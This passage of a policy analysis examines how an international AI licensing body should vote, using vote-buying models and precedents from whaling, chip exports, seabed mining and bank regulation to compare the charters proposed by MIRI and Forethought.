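### What surveys show about voting rules

The best direct evidence on whether the public minds majority voting comes from climate policy. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States in February 2016. Each person read about one of four randomly assigned versions of a 190-country "Global Climate Conference". The conference decided either by consensus or by majority, and its decisions took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature approved them.

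Neither change significantly affected whether people thought the conference had an important role in society or should continue to make decisions. Anderson and colleagues conclude that governments can give international institutions more authority than many people assume.

The estimates are too imprecise to be very reassuring. The strongest version combines majority voting with automatic effect, and the weakest combines consensus with legislative approval. In Germany, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share who thought the conference had an important role runs from 15 percentage points lower under the strongest version to 3 points higher. In the United States, it runs from 5 points lower to 13 points higher. A government would care a great deal about a 15-point fall in support. German respondents also didn't think that majority voting gave their country significantly less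 control than consensus did, so the voting rule may have made little impression on them.

Across both countries, 872 people agreed at least somewhat that the conference was undemocratic, and 1,591 disagreed. The most common reason for agreeing was the participation of undemocratic countries, followed by the influence of business. Of those who disagreed, 65% mentioned the voting rule as a reason. An AI body with China as a member and a few very rich firms as applicants would face both complaints, whatever its voting threshold.

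Findings about climate may also not apply to other subjects. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Participants cared whether an organisation was democratic, expert and fair, both in how it made decisions and in what it achieved. But more of these qualities mattered for the IMF than for the UN Security Council, and the fewest mattered for the UN's climate body.

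Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* suggests that people's existing beliefs and cultural conflicts probably determine what they think of climate organisations. Anderson and colleagues therefore tested the effect of voting rules in the field where institutional design seems to matter least. Opinions about AI may be less fixed, so the voting rule could matter more there.

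Dellmuth and colleagues also cite work by Tana Johnson, who found that people see organisations as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. A great-power veto may therefore reduce public support for an organisation even if no state ever uses the veto.

*Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) compares 49 international organisations. Its staff survey, the source of the earlier finding that consensus rules go with poorer problem-solving, also covered legitimacy. According to Forethought, legitimacy ratings were higher where organisations let non-state groups take part and where diplomats deliberated rather than just bargained. Forethought does not list consensus as a feature that raises legitimacy. These are correlations between opinions, and organisations may require consensus because their problems are harder.

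None of these studies was about AI, and Anderson and colleagues did not tell respondents that their own country had lost a vote. People may accept majority voting in the abstract and still be furious when foreigners stop a domestic firm or license a training run that their government calls reckless. A better experiment would tell respondents that an AI body had overruled their government by ten votes to five. It would vary the voting rule, the published reasons and the right to appeal.

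### Scientific consensus and public buy-in as a voting rule

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

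The two conditions sensibly let experts judge how large the danger is and the public judge whether it is acceptable. The statement leaves out the details, which is reasonable for a public appeal. But anyone writing it into a charter has to supply them, and they largely determine how long the prohibition lasts.

To apply the scientific condition, a body has to decide which experts count, how many must agree, and what they must agree on. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% put the chance below 10%, which would have counted as consensus under a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and fewer experts would have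 agreed that the danger was below a stricter limit.

A single scientist would have a veto only if "consensus" meant that nobody objected, as it often does in diplomacy. But if 90% of 1,000 experts had to agree, any 101 of them could keep the prohibition in place. A large developer might employ that many, and could then stop a rival's project. Leaving developers' employees out of the count would prevent this, and those employees could still give evidence.

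The level of measurement matters even more for public support. Suppose the body has fifteen member countries and "strong" support means 60% in an opinion poll.

| Where support must reach 60% | Who can keep the prohibition |
|---|---|
| In every member country | The public of any one country |
| In at least ten of the fifteen | The publics of any six countries |
| Across all fifteen populations together | Mainly the publics of the largest countries |

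If each country independently had an 80% chance of reaching 60%, there would be a 4% chance that all fifteen did and a 94% chance that at least ten did. But opinion in different countries often moves together, which would make agreement in all fifteen more likely. Poll results also depend on how the question is worded, and firms can influence them by advertising. A poll measures very little in a country where people are afraid to criticise the government.

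Someone must also declare that both conditions hold, and whoever has that power could use it as a veto. The prohibition continues by default, so an official could preserve it by never commissioning a survey. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under a council that would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and they would require only a small number of parties to change the agreement. Each of the two members would have a veto unless either could act alone.

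A licensing body could survey experts and the public every year on questions fixed in advance and publish the results. Its members would still vote on whether to lift the prohibition, but lifting it could take twelve votes instead of ten if either survey showed too little agreement. This would give up the statement's promise that the prohibition won't be lifted without scientific and public agreement. People who want to keep that promise would need to write the required survey percentages into the charter and accept that the prohibition may last for decades.

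### Requirements a reviewer can check

A reviewer should first look for the legal basis of the body's powers. The treaty or statute should specify which runs the body can refuse and that its decisions bind the members who lost the vote. Powers that a legislature wrote for another purpose, such as export controls, are a weak basis. National parliaments should approve the charter but not each licence, because approving each licence would let any one of them veto a run.

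Conflict-of-interest rules should cover members, evaluators and the judges who hear appeals. The reviewer can compare the public register of jobs, shares and research grants with the list of members who withdrew from each case. If the body licenses a few very large companies and no one ever withdraws from a case, the rules probably aren't working.

Published reasons should be specific enough to constrain the next decision. One way to test this is to ask outside experts to predict the hidden results of ten past cases from the reasons published in earlier ones. If the experts do no better than chance, the reasons probably don't explain how the members decide.

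The charter also needs an appeal process in which a pending appeal cannot restart a dangerous run. A court that cancels a decision usually puts the parties back where they were before it, so the effect of cancelling a refusal depends on the default rule. If the default is refusal, the firm still has no licence and must wait for a new vote. If the default is approval and the deadline has passed, the run could go ahead without anyone having approved it. Cancelling an order to withdraw a model would put the model back into use.

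To prevent this, the charter should require a run or model to stay switched off until the body votes again, even if the firm wins its appeal. The court could give the body 14 days to vote and exclude any member whose conflict of interest affected the first vote. The court should review whether the body followed its rules and considered the evidence, and leave the judgement about danger to the members. A firm that wins its appeal but gets no prompt vote should receive compensation, so that the body cannot use delay to make an unlawful refusal permanent.

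A run should normally continue during an appeal against its approval, because an automatic stop would let any competitor block it for months by going to court. But the court should be able to pause the run quickly if the challenger has good evidence of a serious flaw, such as the firm hiding a test result from the members. Non-member governments should also be able to bring these challenges, since they have no vote.

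Finally, the body should review its voting rule every three years or so. The existing rule should stay in force during the review, so that nobody can extract concessions by letting it lapse. The most useful figure for the review is how often each member is outvoted. In the earlier example, where members judge independently and are right 80% of the time, an honest member would disagree with the result in about 24 of 113 decisions a year. A member outvoted in 60 may be a poor judge, which the test cases suggested earlier could show. If it judges as well as the others, the majority is probably overriding its interests repeatedly, and the member has little reason to accept the next decision that goes against it.

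## When the applicants are a few very large firms

A record of how often each member is outvoted would not show whether an applicant had bought the majority. Frontier developers have far more money than the people voting on their applications, and more than some governments. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a committee can cost less to corrupt than a single person, so requiring ten votes may not be a safeguard, even though a firm would have to corrupt ten people instead of one official.

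### How to buy a vote for almost nothing

Suppose a run is so dangerous that each of the fifteen members would need $100 million to accept it. The firm promises each of them $1,000 for a yes vote, plus $100 million if that vote is decisive. Each member then does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. If the others will approve the run anyway, voting no only loses the $1,000. If they will reject it anyway, voting yes earns $1,000 and does no harm. If exactly nine others vote yes, this member's vote decides the matter, but the $100 million makes up for the result and the $1,000 leaves the member ahead.

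All fifteen members vote yes. Approval needs only ten votes, so no single vote is decisive. The firm spends $15,000. The scheme also works if only eleven members accept, since each of them can expect ten others to vote yes.

Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the firm must pay each of the fifteen members the full $100 million, or $1.5 billion in total. Winning over a single official with the same objection would cost it $100 million. Removing vetoes can thus make a body much cheaper to capture. Raising the threshold from ten votes to twelve, or even fourteen, does not help, because the firm can still get one more yes vote than it needs.

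Dal Bó's key condition in the journal version, *Bribing Voters* (2007), is that the buyer can reward decisive votes differently from others. If the firm can pay only according to the result, for example because the ballot is secret, it must pay in full as many members as the threshold requires.

| Votes needed | Firm can pay extra for a decisive vote | Firm can pay only for the result |
|---|---|---|
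| 8 | almost nothing | $800 million |
| 10 | almost nothing | $1 billion |
| 12 | almost nothing | $1.2 billion |
| 15 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The scheme could easily fail in practice. No court will enforce a bribe, so members must trust the firm to pay the promised $100 million. Any member can also go to the police, and a rival bidding for the same votes would raise the price. But Dal Bó points out that a big company dealing with many committees over the years may want a reputation for keeping such promises. With 113 decisions a year and six regular applicants, each firm would come before the body about nineteen times a year, which is often enough to build that reputation.

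Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, study a less powerful buyer, who can pay only for a yes vote and does not know how strongly each member opposes the proposal. Capture is then cheap but not free. In their example, a proposal needs two of three votes, and each member would lose between 0 and 1 if it passed. Paying two members enough to guarantee their votes costs 2 in total. Paying all three costs only about 0.89, because each is less likely to cast the decisive vote and so accepts a smaller payment.

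If the fifteen members' losses lie anywhere between zero and $200 million, Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formula puts the price of buying the vote at about $430 million with a threshold of ten and $600 million with a threshold of twelve. Under unanimity the price is $3 billion. They also find that the cheapest way to buy the vote is to bribe at least about 50% more members than the threshold, or everyone if the body is too small for that. A bought vote would therefore tend to pass by a wide margin, which is another reason to check unanimous licences before they take effect.

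An earlier version of their paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, applies the idea to Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader convicted of jury tampering in 1964. Testimony suggests that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the others, and people who think the result is settled have little reason to hold out.

A large developer could influence a member without offering cash. It could offer the member a job after their term or build a data centre in their country, and both may be legal. The charter should therefore bar members from working for an applicant or investing in one for several years after they leave, and require applicants to disclose their investments in every member state.

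These rules need to make only some of the fifteen members incorruptible. If six members oppose a run and cannot be bought, the firm cannot get the ten votes it needs. If there are only five, the firm needs all ten of the others, so each of their votes is decisive and the price is $1 billion. If there are only four, eleven members could be bought and the firm needs just ten of them, so the price falls back to almost nothing.

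### What the remedies cost

A secret ballot is the simplest remedy, because the firm cannot check how the members it pays have voted. But it also prevents everyone else from holding members responsible for their votes. Public voting can also protect a body if members suffer personally for supporting a bad decision, because the firm would have to compensate each of its eleven supporters for that harm, even when none of their votes was decisive. With the figures above, public voting protects better than a secret ballot once a yes vote does more than about $91 million of damage to a member's career and reputation. This assumes that members suffer no such damage under a secret ballot.

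Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless the pressure on individual members is both strong and well informed. He thinks this fits central banks. At the time, the European Central Bank, whose board members could come under national pressure, kept its votes secret, while the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve published theirs.

Publishing each vote therefore suits an AI body made up of independent experts, whose peers can recognise a bad argument. It suits state representatives less well, especially if voters at home would punish them for opposing a national champion. A body of state representatives could publish the vote total and the reasons on both sides, and give the individual votes only to an ethics inspector. Outsiders would then have to trust the inspector to notice if a member always voted in one firm's favour.

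Random panels make bribery riskier. Suppose the charter sets up a pool of 60 qualified people and draws fifteen by lot just before each vote. A firm that wants to be sure of the result must approach nearly all of them. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting an approach, the chance that at least one reports it is 43% when the firm approaches eleven people and 95% when it approaches all 60. But all 60 would have to prepare for every case, and nobody would be responsible for the pattern of decisions over a year. States would also be reluctant to join a body in which the draw could leave them without a vote.

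Another remedy is to divide the work between regulators. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show in a model that splitting tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can limit their scope for collusion with the firm. A regulator who sees only part of the evidence can offer the firm less in a corrupt deal. They note that the result depends on regulators making only offers that the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that a firm facing two regulators instead of one profits less from its private information, but that the outcome is also less efficient.

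The licensing body could have two evaluation offices with separate budgets, each sending its full results to every member. If each office had a 10% chance of hiding a bad result to help the firm, and they acted independently, both would hide it 1% of the time. But each office could blame the other if something went wrong, so the charter should assign each test to a named office. It should not require both offices to approve a run, because each would then have a veto.

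Dal Bó also suggests letting members change the voting rule. Before a licence vote, they would decide by secret ballot whether this case needed unanimity. If six votes were enough to switch to unanimity, a firm would have to pay ten members in full to prevent it. Under the ten-vote rule, it takes six members to block a licence, but after a switch any one member could. The body should therefore reserve this procedure for cases with some evidence of bribery.

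### Votes and aid at the whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission has several of the features that make votes worth buying. Each country has one vote, nobody has a veto, votes are public, and any country can join for a modest fee. Membership grew from 40 to 70 between 1991 and 2006, and the new members included landlocked Mongolia and Mali, which voted with Japan in favour of whaling.

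Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, compared these votes with foreign aid. After a country joined the pro-whaling bloc, Japanese aid to it rose by about $9 per person within a year and by another $9 the year after, then stayed at that level. For an island state of 100,000 people, the combined increase is about $1.8 million a year. Aid from the United States, Britain and France, which oppose whaling, fell by about $19 per person.

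Japan's aid changed only after countries had joined the bloc, which is good evidence that Japan rewarded votes, but it does not show that any government agreed to sell its vote. Western aid had started to fall beforehand, so some countries may have turned to Japan because they were losing other donors.

The more sensational claims remain allegations. In 2010 the Sunday Times secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating with reporters posing as representatives of a Swiss billionaire seeking votes against whaling, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010). FiskerForum lists the countries as St Kitts and Nevis, Grenada, the Marshall Islands, Kiribati, Guinea and Ivory Coast, and reports that Japan denied paying other members' costs. The Independent noted that nobody had proved earlier claims about cash payments.

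In 2002 a Japanese official argued that Japan gave 187 times as much aid to India, which opposed whaling, as to St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it (Scoop, *False Vote Buying Allegations*, 2002). But India had nearly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about 50 times as much per person. Small islands often get more aid per person from any donor, so these figures don't show whether Japan's aid bought votes.

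Japan also proposed a secret ballot at every meeting from 2001 to 2006, according to Dippel. Japan was accused of buying votes, and secrecy would have made it harder to check what it got for its money. But secrecy would also have made it harder for Western donors to punish Japan's supporters by cutting their aid, which may be why Japan proposed it.

Japan never won the supermajority it needed to lift the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling, and it left the commission in 2019. The high threshold kept the ban in place, but open membership let both sides recruit countries to vote with them. An AI charter should make new members wait, perhaps for two years, before they can vote on licences. Otherwise a firm's host state could bring in friendly governments just before an important case.

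### One official and one chip company

Concentrating the decision in one office has its own risks, as the US Commerce Department's licensing of advanced chip exports to China shows. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, wanted to sell its H200 chip there. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell the chip to approved customers.

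Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 show that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

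Other claims rest on press reports or are still under investigation. According to the New York Times, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions, but so far this is only a suspicion.

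The established facts show how much can depend on a relationship between two people. When Huang resigned in November over a personal scandal, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly, and it reinstated Huang eleven days after he left. The facts don't prove that Nvidia captured the department. Lobbying is legal, and the administration may have had its own reasons to sell chips to China.

Fixed terms would protect the decision better than extra votes. Replacing the commerce secretary with fifteen members would have changed little if the president could dismiss all fifteen. Prompt publication would also help, since outsiders saw these licensing records only six months after the period they covered. An AI body could publish each licence within a week and disclose every meeting between a member and an applicant.

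### Power over the evidence

A firm that cannot influence how members vote may still influence what they know, because it builds the model, keeps the logs and usually runs the first tests. Suppose a dangerous model passes any given test half the time. If the body chooses three tests in advance, the model passes all three only 12.5% of the time. If the firm instead runs ten tests and chooses which three to submit, it can show three passes 95% of the time without faking any results.

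The charter should therefore require firms to register each safety test before running it and to report every result. The body's staff should choose some of the tests and check that the model they receive is the one the firm means to release. If logs are missing, members should treat the test as failed, because a firm would otherwise gain by losing them. Enforcing these rules would take few staff with four to six regular applicants, since the body could keep ten inspectors inside each firm with 40 to 60 people. It should rotate them, because inspectors who spend years in one company may come to see its problems as their own.

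Repeated applications also give the body some influence over the firm's behaviour. If a developer hides a result in March and needs another licence in April, members can demand more evidence from it. A regulator of thousands of small firms has much less of this influence, because it may not inspect the same firm again for years.

### How The Metals Company found a second regulator

A firm that dislikes one regulator may look for another. The Canadian firm The Metals Company explores for metal-rich nodules on the Pacific floor through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The International Seabed Authority granted the subsidiaries' exploration contracts in 2011 and 2012, each covering about 75,000 square kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. To mine commercially, they would need rules that the Authority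 has been drafting since 2014 and has not finished. The Authority's voting rule favours applicants, but that did not help while the mining rules were late.

In April 2025 Trump signed an executive order to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. The Metals Company's US subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that month. It filed a larger application in early 2026, under a new process that combines exploration and mining. The proposed mining area grew from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to the company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026).

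NOAA later found The Metals Company's seabed mining application fully compliant, and the company expected a final decision by the end of March 2027 (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). By 9 November 2026, it expected the decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation groups have sued, alleging that NOAA certified an exploration application without letting the public see the studies behind it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

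The Seabed Authority responded by investigating whether contractors that bypassed it had broken their contracts. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) says the company's American application largely prompted the inquiry. Both subsidiaries then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contentious proceedings brought there.

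According to The Metals Company's own account, *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), the judges unanimously ordered the Authority in July 2026 to respect due process and to give the subsidiaries enough information to answer the inquiry. The orders are provisional and do not settle whether the subsidiaries broke their contracts.

At its meeting that month, the Authority delayed the mining rules again and extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). The company has so far kept an international contract even though it is also seeking an American permit in the same part of the Pacific. However, Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes growing legal risks for firms that mine under American authority alone.

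An AI charter could state that a firm loses its existing licences if the body refuses a run and the firm carries it out elsewhere. The charter should also set out how the firm would learn of the accusation and answer it. The Seabed Authority had to defend its procedure in court before it could finish its inquiry, and an AI body in the same position could lose months.

### Why an AI developer would find it harder to leave

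A developer can copy a finished model to another country in hours, but it cannot move a data centre. It also needs a steady supply of advanced chips, nearly all of which come from one Taiwanese manufacturer using machines from one Dutch company. If the countries that control this supply join the body, they can deny chips to anyone who trains without a licence and close their markets to the resulting model. A firm that earns 70% of its revenue in member states would have to give up that income to get around a refused licence.

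This leverage works only if members know where the chips are. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of new chips to look for tampering. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips. Small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably go undetected, but Aarne and Petrie think the largest training runs would not.

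Another gap is that developers can rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. Chinese developers could rent restricted American chips in overseas data centres until an interim rule in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. An AI body's rules should therefore apply to whoever uses the chips as well as whoever owns them. Chip suppliers also have to be willing to lose sales, and the H200 decision shows that they may not be, even when the buyer is in a rival country.

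A firm's threat to move is strongest when a powerful state invites it in, as the United States did with seabed mining. A licensing body without the United States would have little power over American developers. Even if the United States were a member, the others would need a way to respond if it left and took the firms with it. Controlling part of the chip supply would give them one.

### When a firm is too important to refuse

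Governments may hesitate to refuse a firm if a large part of the economy depends on it. Big banks pose the same problem, but American regulators have sometimes ruled against them. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected the resolution plans of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. These plans explain how a bank could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system or needing public money.

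The banks had until 1 October to correct their plans. If they failed, the regulators could require more capital or restrict their growth, and after two more years could order them to sell parts of their business. Four banks fixed the problems but Wells Fargo did not, so in December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted these limits in April 2017, after it submitted a better plan.

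The banks controlled much of the evidence because they wrote the plans, but they had to convince the regulators that it was good enough. They could hardly move abroad without losing their American customers. The penalties were also mild enough for the regulators to use. Stopping Wells Fargo from buying companies harmed almost nobody else, whereas closing it would have caused the crisis that the plans were meant to prevent.

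The episode also shows how requiring a joint decision lets either agency veto a rejection, since a rejection had legal force only if both agreed. In 2014 the FDIC found eleven banks' plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the legal deadline and penalties did not apply. In 2016 the FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither rejection had legal force.

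Rejecting a plan is much easier than refusing a product, and even a good plan may go unused. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. The 2016 case therefore shows that regulators can discipline very large firms before a crisis, but it is much weaker evidence that they would let one fail.

If hospitals, banks or governments rely on a developer's model, a licensing body could require a similar plan from that developer. The plan would explain how customers could switch within 72 hours to an older licensed version or to another supplier. The staff would test it with a few real customers every year. If the plan failed the test, the developer could not sign up new customers until it had fixed the problem. Members would then be less afraid to suspend a dangerous model, because they would know how its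 users could switch.

### Rivals who want a refusal

When there are only a few applicants, each refusal helps the other firms, so a rival might try to buy one. The cost would depend on the voting threshold. Suppose that ballots are secret and that each member would want $100 million to change their vote in either direction. Under a ten-vote rule, buying approval takes ten members and costs $1 billion, while buying a refusal takes six and costs $600 million. Unanimity makes approval most expensive to buy, at $1.5 billion, but it also makes refusal cheapest, because a rival can block any run by paying one member $100 million.

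Rivals can also lobby openly. American law protects this even when their aim is to harm a competitor, as the Supreme Court held in 1961 in a dispute between railways and truckers. The licensing body should still listen to rivals, because few other people know enough to find a flaw in a frontier model. But it should take their evidence in writing, send it to the applicant for a reply, and have its own staff repeat any test that could decide the case.

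Developers also try to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political committee, campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, in his 2026 race for Congress. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such splits make it less likely that all the applicants will capture the licensing body together, but they give each side a reason to fight over appointments.

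The policies developers have endorsed, such as the September accord and Anthropic's draft bill, mostly leave the first decision to the developers. Amodei has gone further by accepting a government power to block unsafe models. It is easier to support such a power before anyone has used it, so a legislator should ask each company whether it would accept a refusal of its next training run, and whose vote it would accept as deciding the matter.

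### Why firms can't simply agree to pause

Even if all the leading developers think a pause is wise, they may still need a licensing body, because a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was dangerous.

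Each firm can still pause by itself, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic would have run a greater legal risk if it had agreed with OpenAI on how long to delay. Firms can share safety research more easily than release dates because sharing research doesn't limit what anyone sells.

A binding order from a licensing body would avoid most of this problem, because the firms would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt joint pauses from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives some protection to voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, though it is unclear whether a pause in AI training would qualify.

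Any exemption should be narrow, because a few large firms could use a pause to keep out smaller rivals. It could cover only the timing of training runs above the licensing limit and expire after 90 days unless ten members voted to extend it. An official should attend every meeting and publish the minutes, and the firms should not discuss prices or customers. Smaller developers below the limit could keep working, which would make it harder for the large firms to use safety as an excuse to stop smaller ones from catching up.

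## Testing complete charters on the same cases

Three of the most detailed charters published for an international AI body would not put the opening example's training run to a vote. Two ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and the example run, at 3 × 10²⁶, is 300 times that limit. The third's treaty text requires permission only above 10²⁷, so the firm could start without it. These charters mostly set limits or run a joint project instead of licensing individual runs. But each sets out who votes and how, so all three can be tested on the same difficult cases.

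### Who votes under each charter

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its drafters call it an illustration and say that they are not well versed in international law.

*Article III* of this book's treaty creates an agency with a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and other countries are elected to the remaining ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, none has a veto, and ten members make a quorum. The council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus, then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Appointing or recalling the director-general, who heads the technical staff, requires a two-thirds vote. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general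 can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The agency decides on training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations without a council vote. Under *Article IV*, a run counts as approved if the agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes.

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, published their agreement in November 2025. It has the same limits, but its council starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus. Either country can veto the decisions of a technical body that does much of the agency's work. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the agreement does license single runs, with a threshold of two out of two.

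Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

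Votes in Intelsat for AGI follow shares. The United States has 52%, and the other eight founders have 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and the last 23% is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, although companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model or amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

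### Four cases

In the first case, evaluators disagree about whether raising a limit would be safe. In the others, a new danger calls for an urgent tightening, a host state opposes a refusal, and some members stay away.

| Case | Book treaty | Scher and colleagues | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators split over raising a limit | A majority of those voting decides, and six votes can be enough | The US or China can block it | The US decides alone |
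| Urgent tightening | Immediate, but lapses after 30 days without a majority | Immediate, but the US or China can end it after 30 days, perhaps sooner | No emergency power, but the US can tighten alone |
| Host state opposes a refusal | The refusal stands, and the host has at most one vote | The refusal stands, but the US or China can block action against itself | Nobody can refuse a run that the US supports |
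| Members stay away | Six absentees stop the council | No quorum rule, so one absentee may or may not stop it | No quorum rule, so the result depends on which votes count |

### Raising a limit when evaluators disagree

Under the book treaty, eight votes raise the limit if all fifteen members vote, and six are enough if only ten attend. If members are as reliable as in the earlier calculations and one proposal in ten is dangerous, the chance that the higher limit is dangerous is 1 in 37 after an eight-to-seven vote and 1 in 145 after a six-to-four vote. The chance is lower in the second case because it depends only on the lead, which is two votes instead of one. The bare majority is therefore a bigger weakness than the low turnout.

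Either risk is hard to reconcile with a preamble that warns of "the deaths of all people". Yet the book treaty requires no more votes to loosen a limit than to tighten one.

It also makes exempting a category of work, such as medical technology, harder than raising the limit for everybody. An exemption takes two-thirds of the council, while a higher general limit takes a majority. If "two-thirds" means two-thirds of those voting, then with ten members voting, an exemption needs seven votes and a higher general limit needs six. Supporters of an exemption who were one vote short could ask for a higher general limit instead.

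They would need the director-general's help, because the treaty gives the technical staff the power to propose such changes. The director-general can block a higher limit by refusing to propose it, and only a two-thirds vote can remove a director-general. This gives some protection against relaxing the limit hastily, but how much depends on who holds the job.

The agreement by Scher and colleagues is safer here because the more cautious of the two countries decides. But its wording does not make fully clear what happens if neither country responds. Under one article, the technical body proposes changes and the council must approve them by consensus. Another lets the body make many changes itself, subject to a veto, so a higher limit could take effect if neither country objects. MIRI's *Summary* describes the second arrangement. The charter should require both countries to explicitly approve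 any increase in the limit.

Intelsat for AGI applies its limit of 10²⁷ operations to models that members train outside the joint project. Its list of major decisions does not include changing that limit, so the United States could raise it alone, even if every evaluator and every other member objected.

### Tightening a limit in an emergency

Suppose the agency discovers that a new training method makes models trained with 5 × 10²³ operations dangerous. One of the book treaty's best features is that the director-general could lower the limit the same day, and no vote could delay the change.

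Thirty days later, the default undoes much of the benefit. If all fifteen council members vote, eight opponents can end the stricter limit. If only ten vote, five opponents are enough, because a tie counts as a rejection. Six members can also end it by not attending. The old limit then returns, even if the agency's staff still think it is dangerous.

It would be better to keep the stricter limit until ten members vote to lift it. A director-general who raised false alarms would cause more trouble under this rule, but ten votes could also remove them. The charter should also specify whether the director-general may issue the same change again on day 31, which the book treaty leaves open. Unlimited repeats would make the council's vote almost meaningless. One reasonable rule would allow a repeat only with new evidence.

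Scher and colleagues keep the 30-day power, but either the United States or China can cancel the change when the 30 days are over. It is unclear whether the two countries' general veto over the technical body also applies during the 30 days. If it does, an emergency limit that hurt Chinese developers would last only until China objected.

Intelsat for AGI has no special procedure for emergencies. The United States could tighten the rules quickly by itself, but nobody else could do so without its agreement. However, the proposal gives the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches in the project's data centres, which appears to let any one founder shut the project down.

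Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Neither arrangement would stop a training run at a private American company outside the project.

### When the host state opposes a refusal

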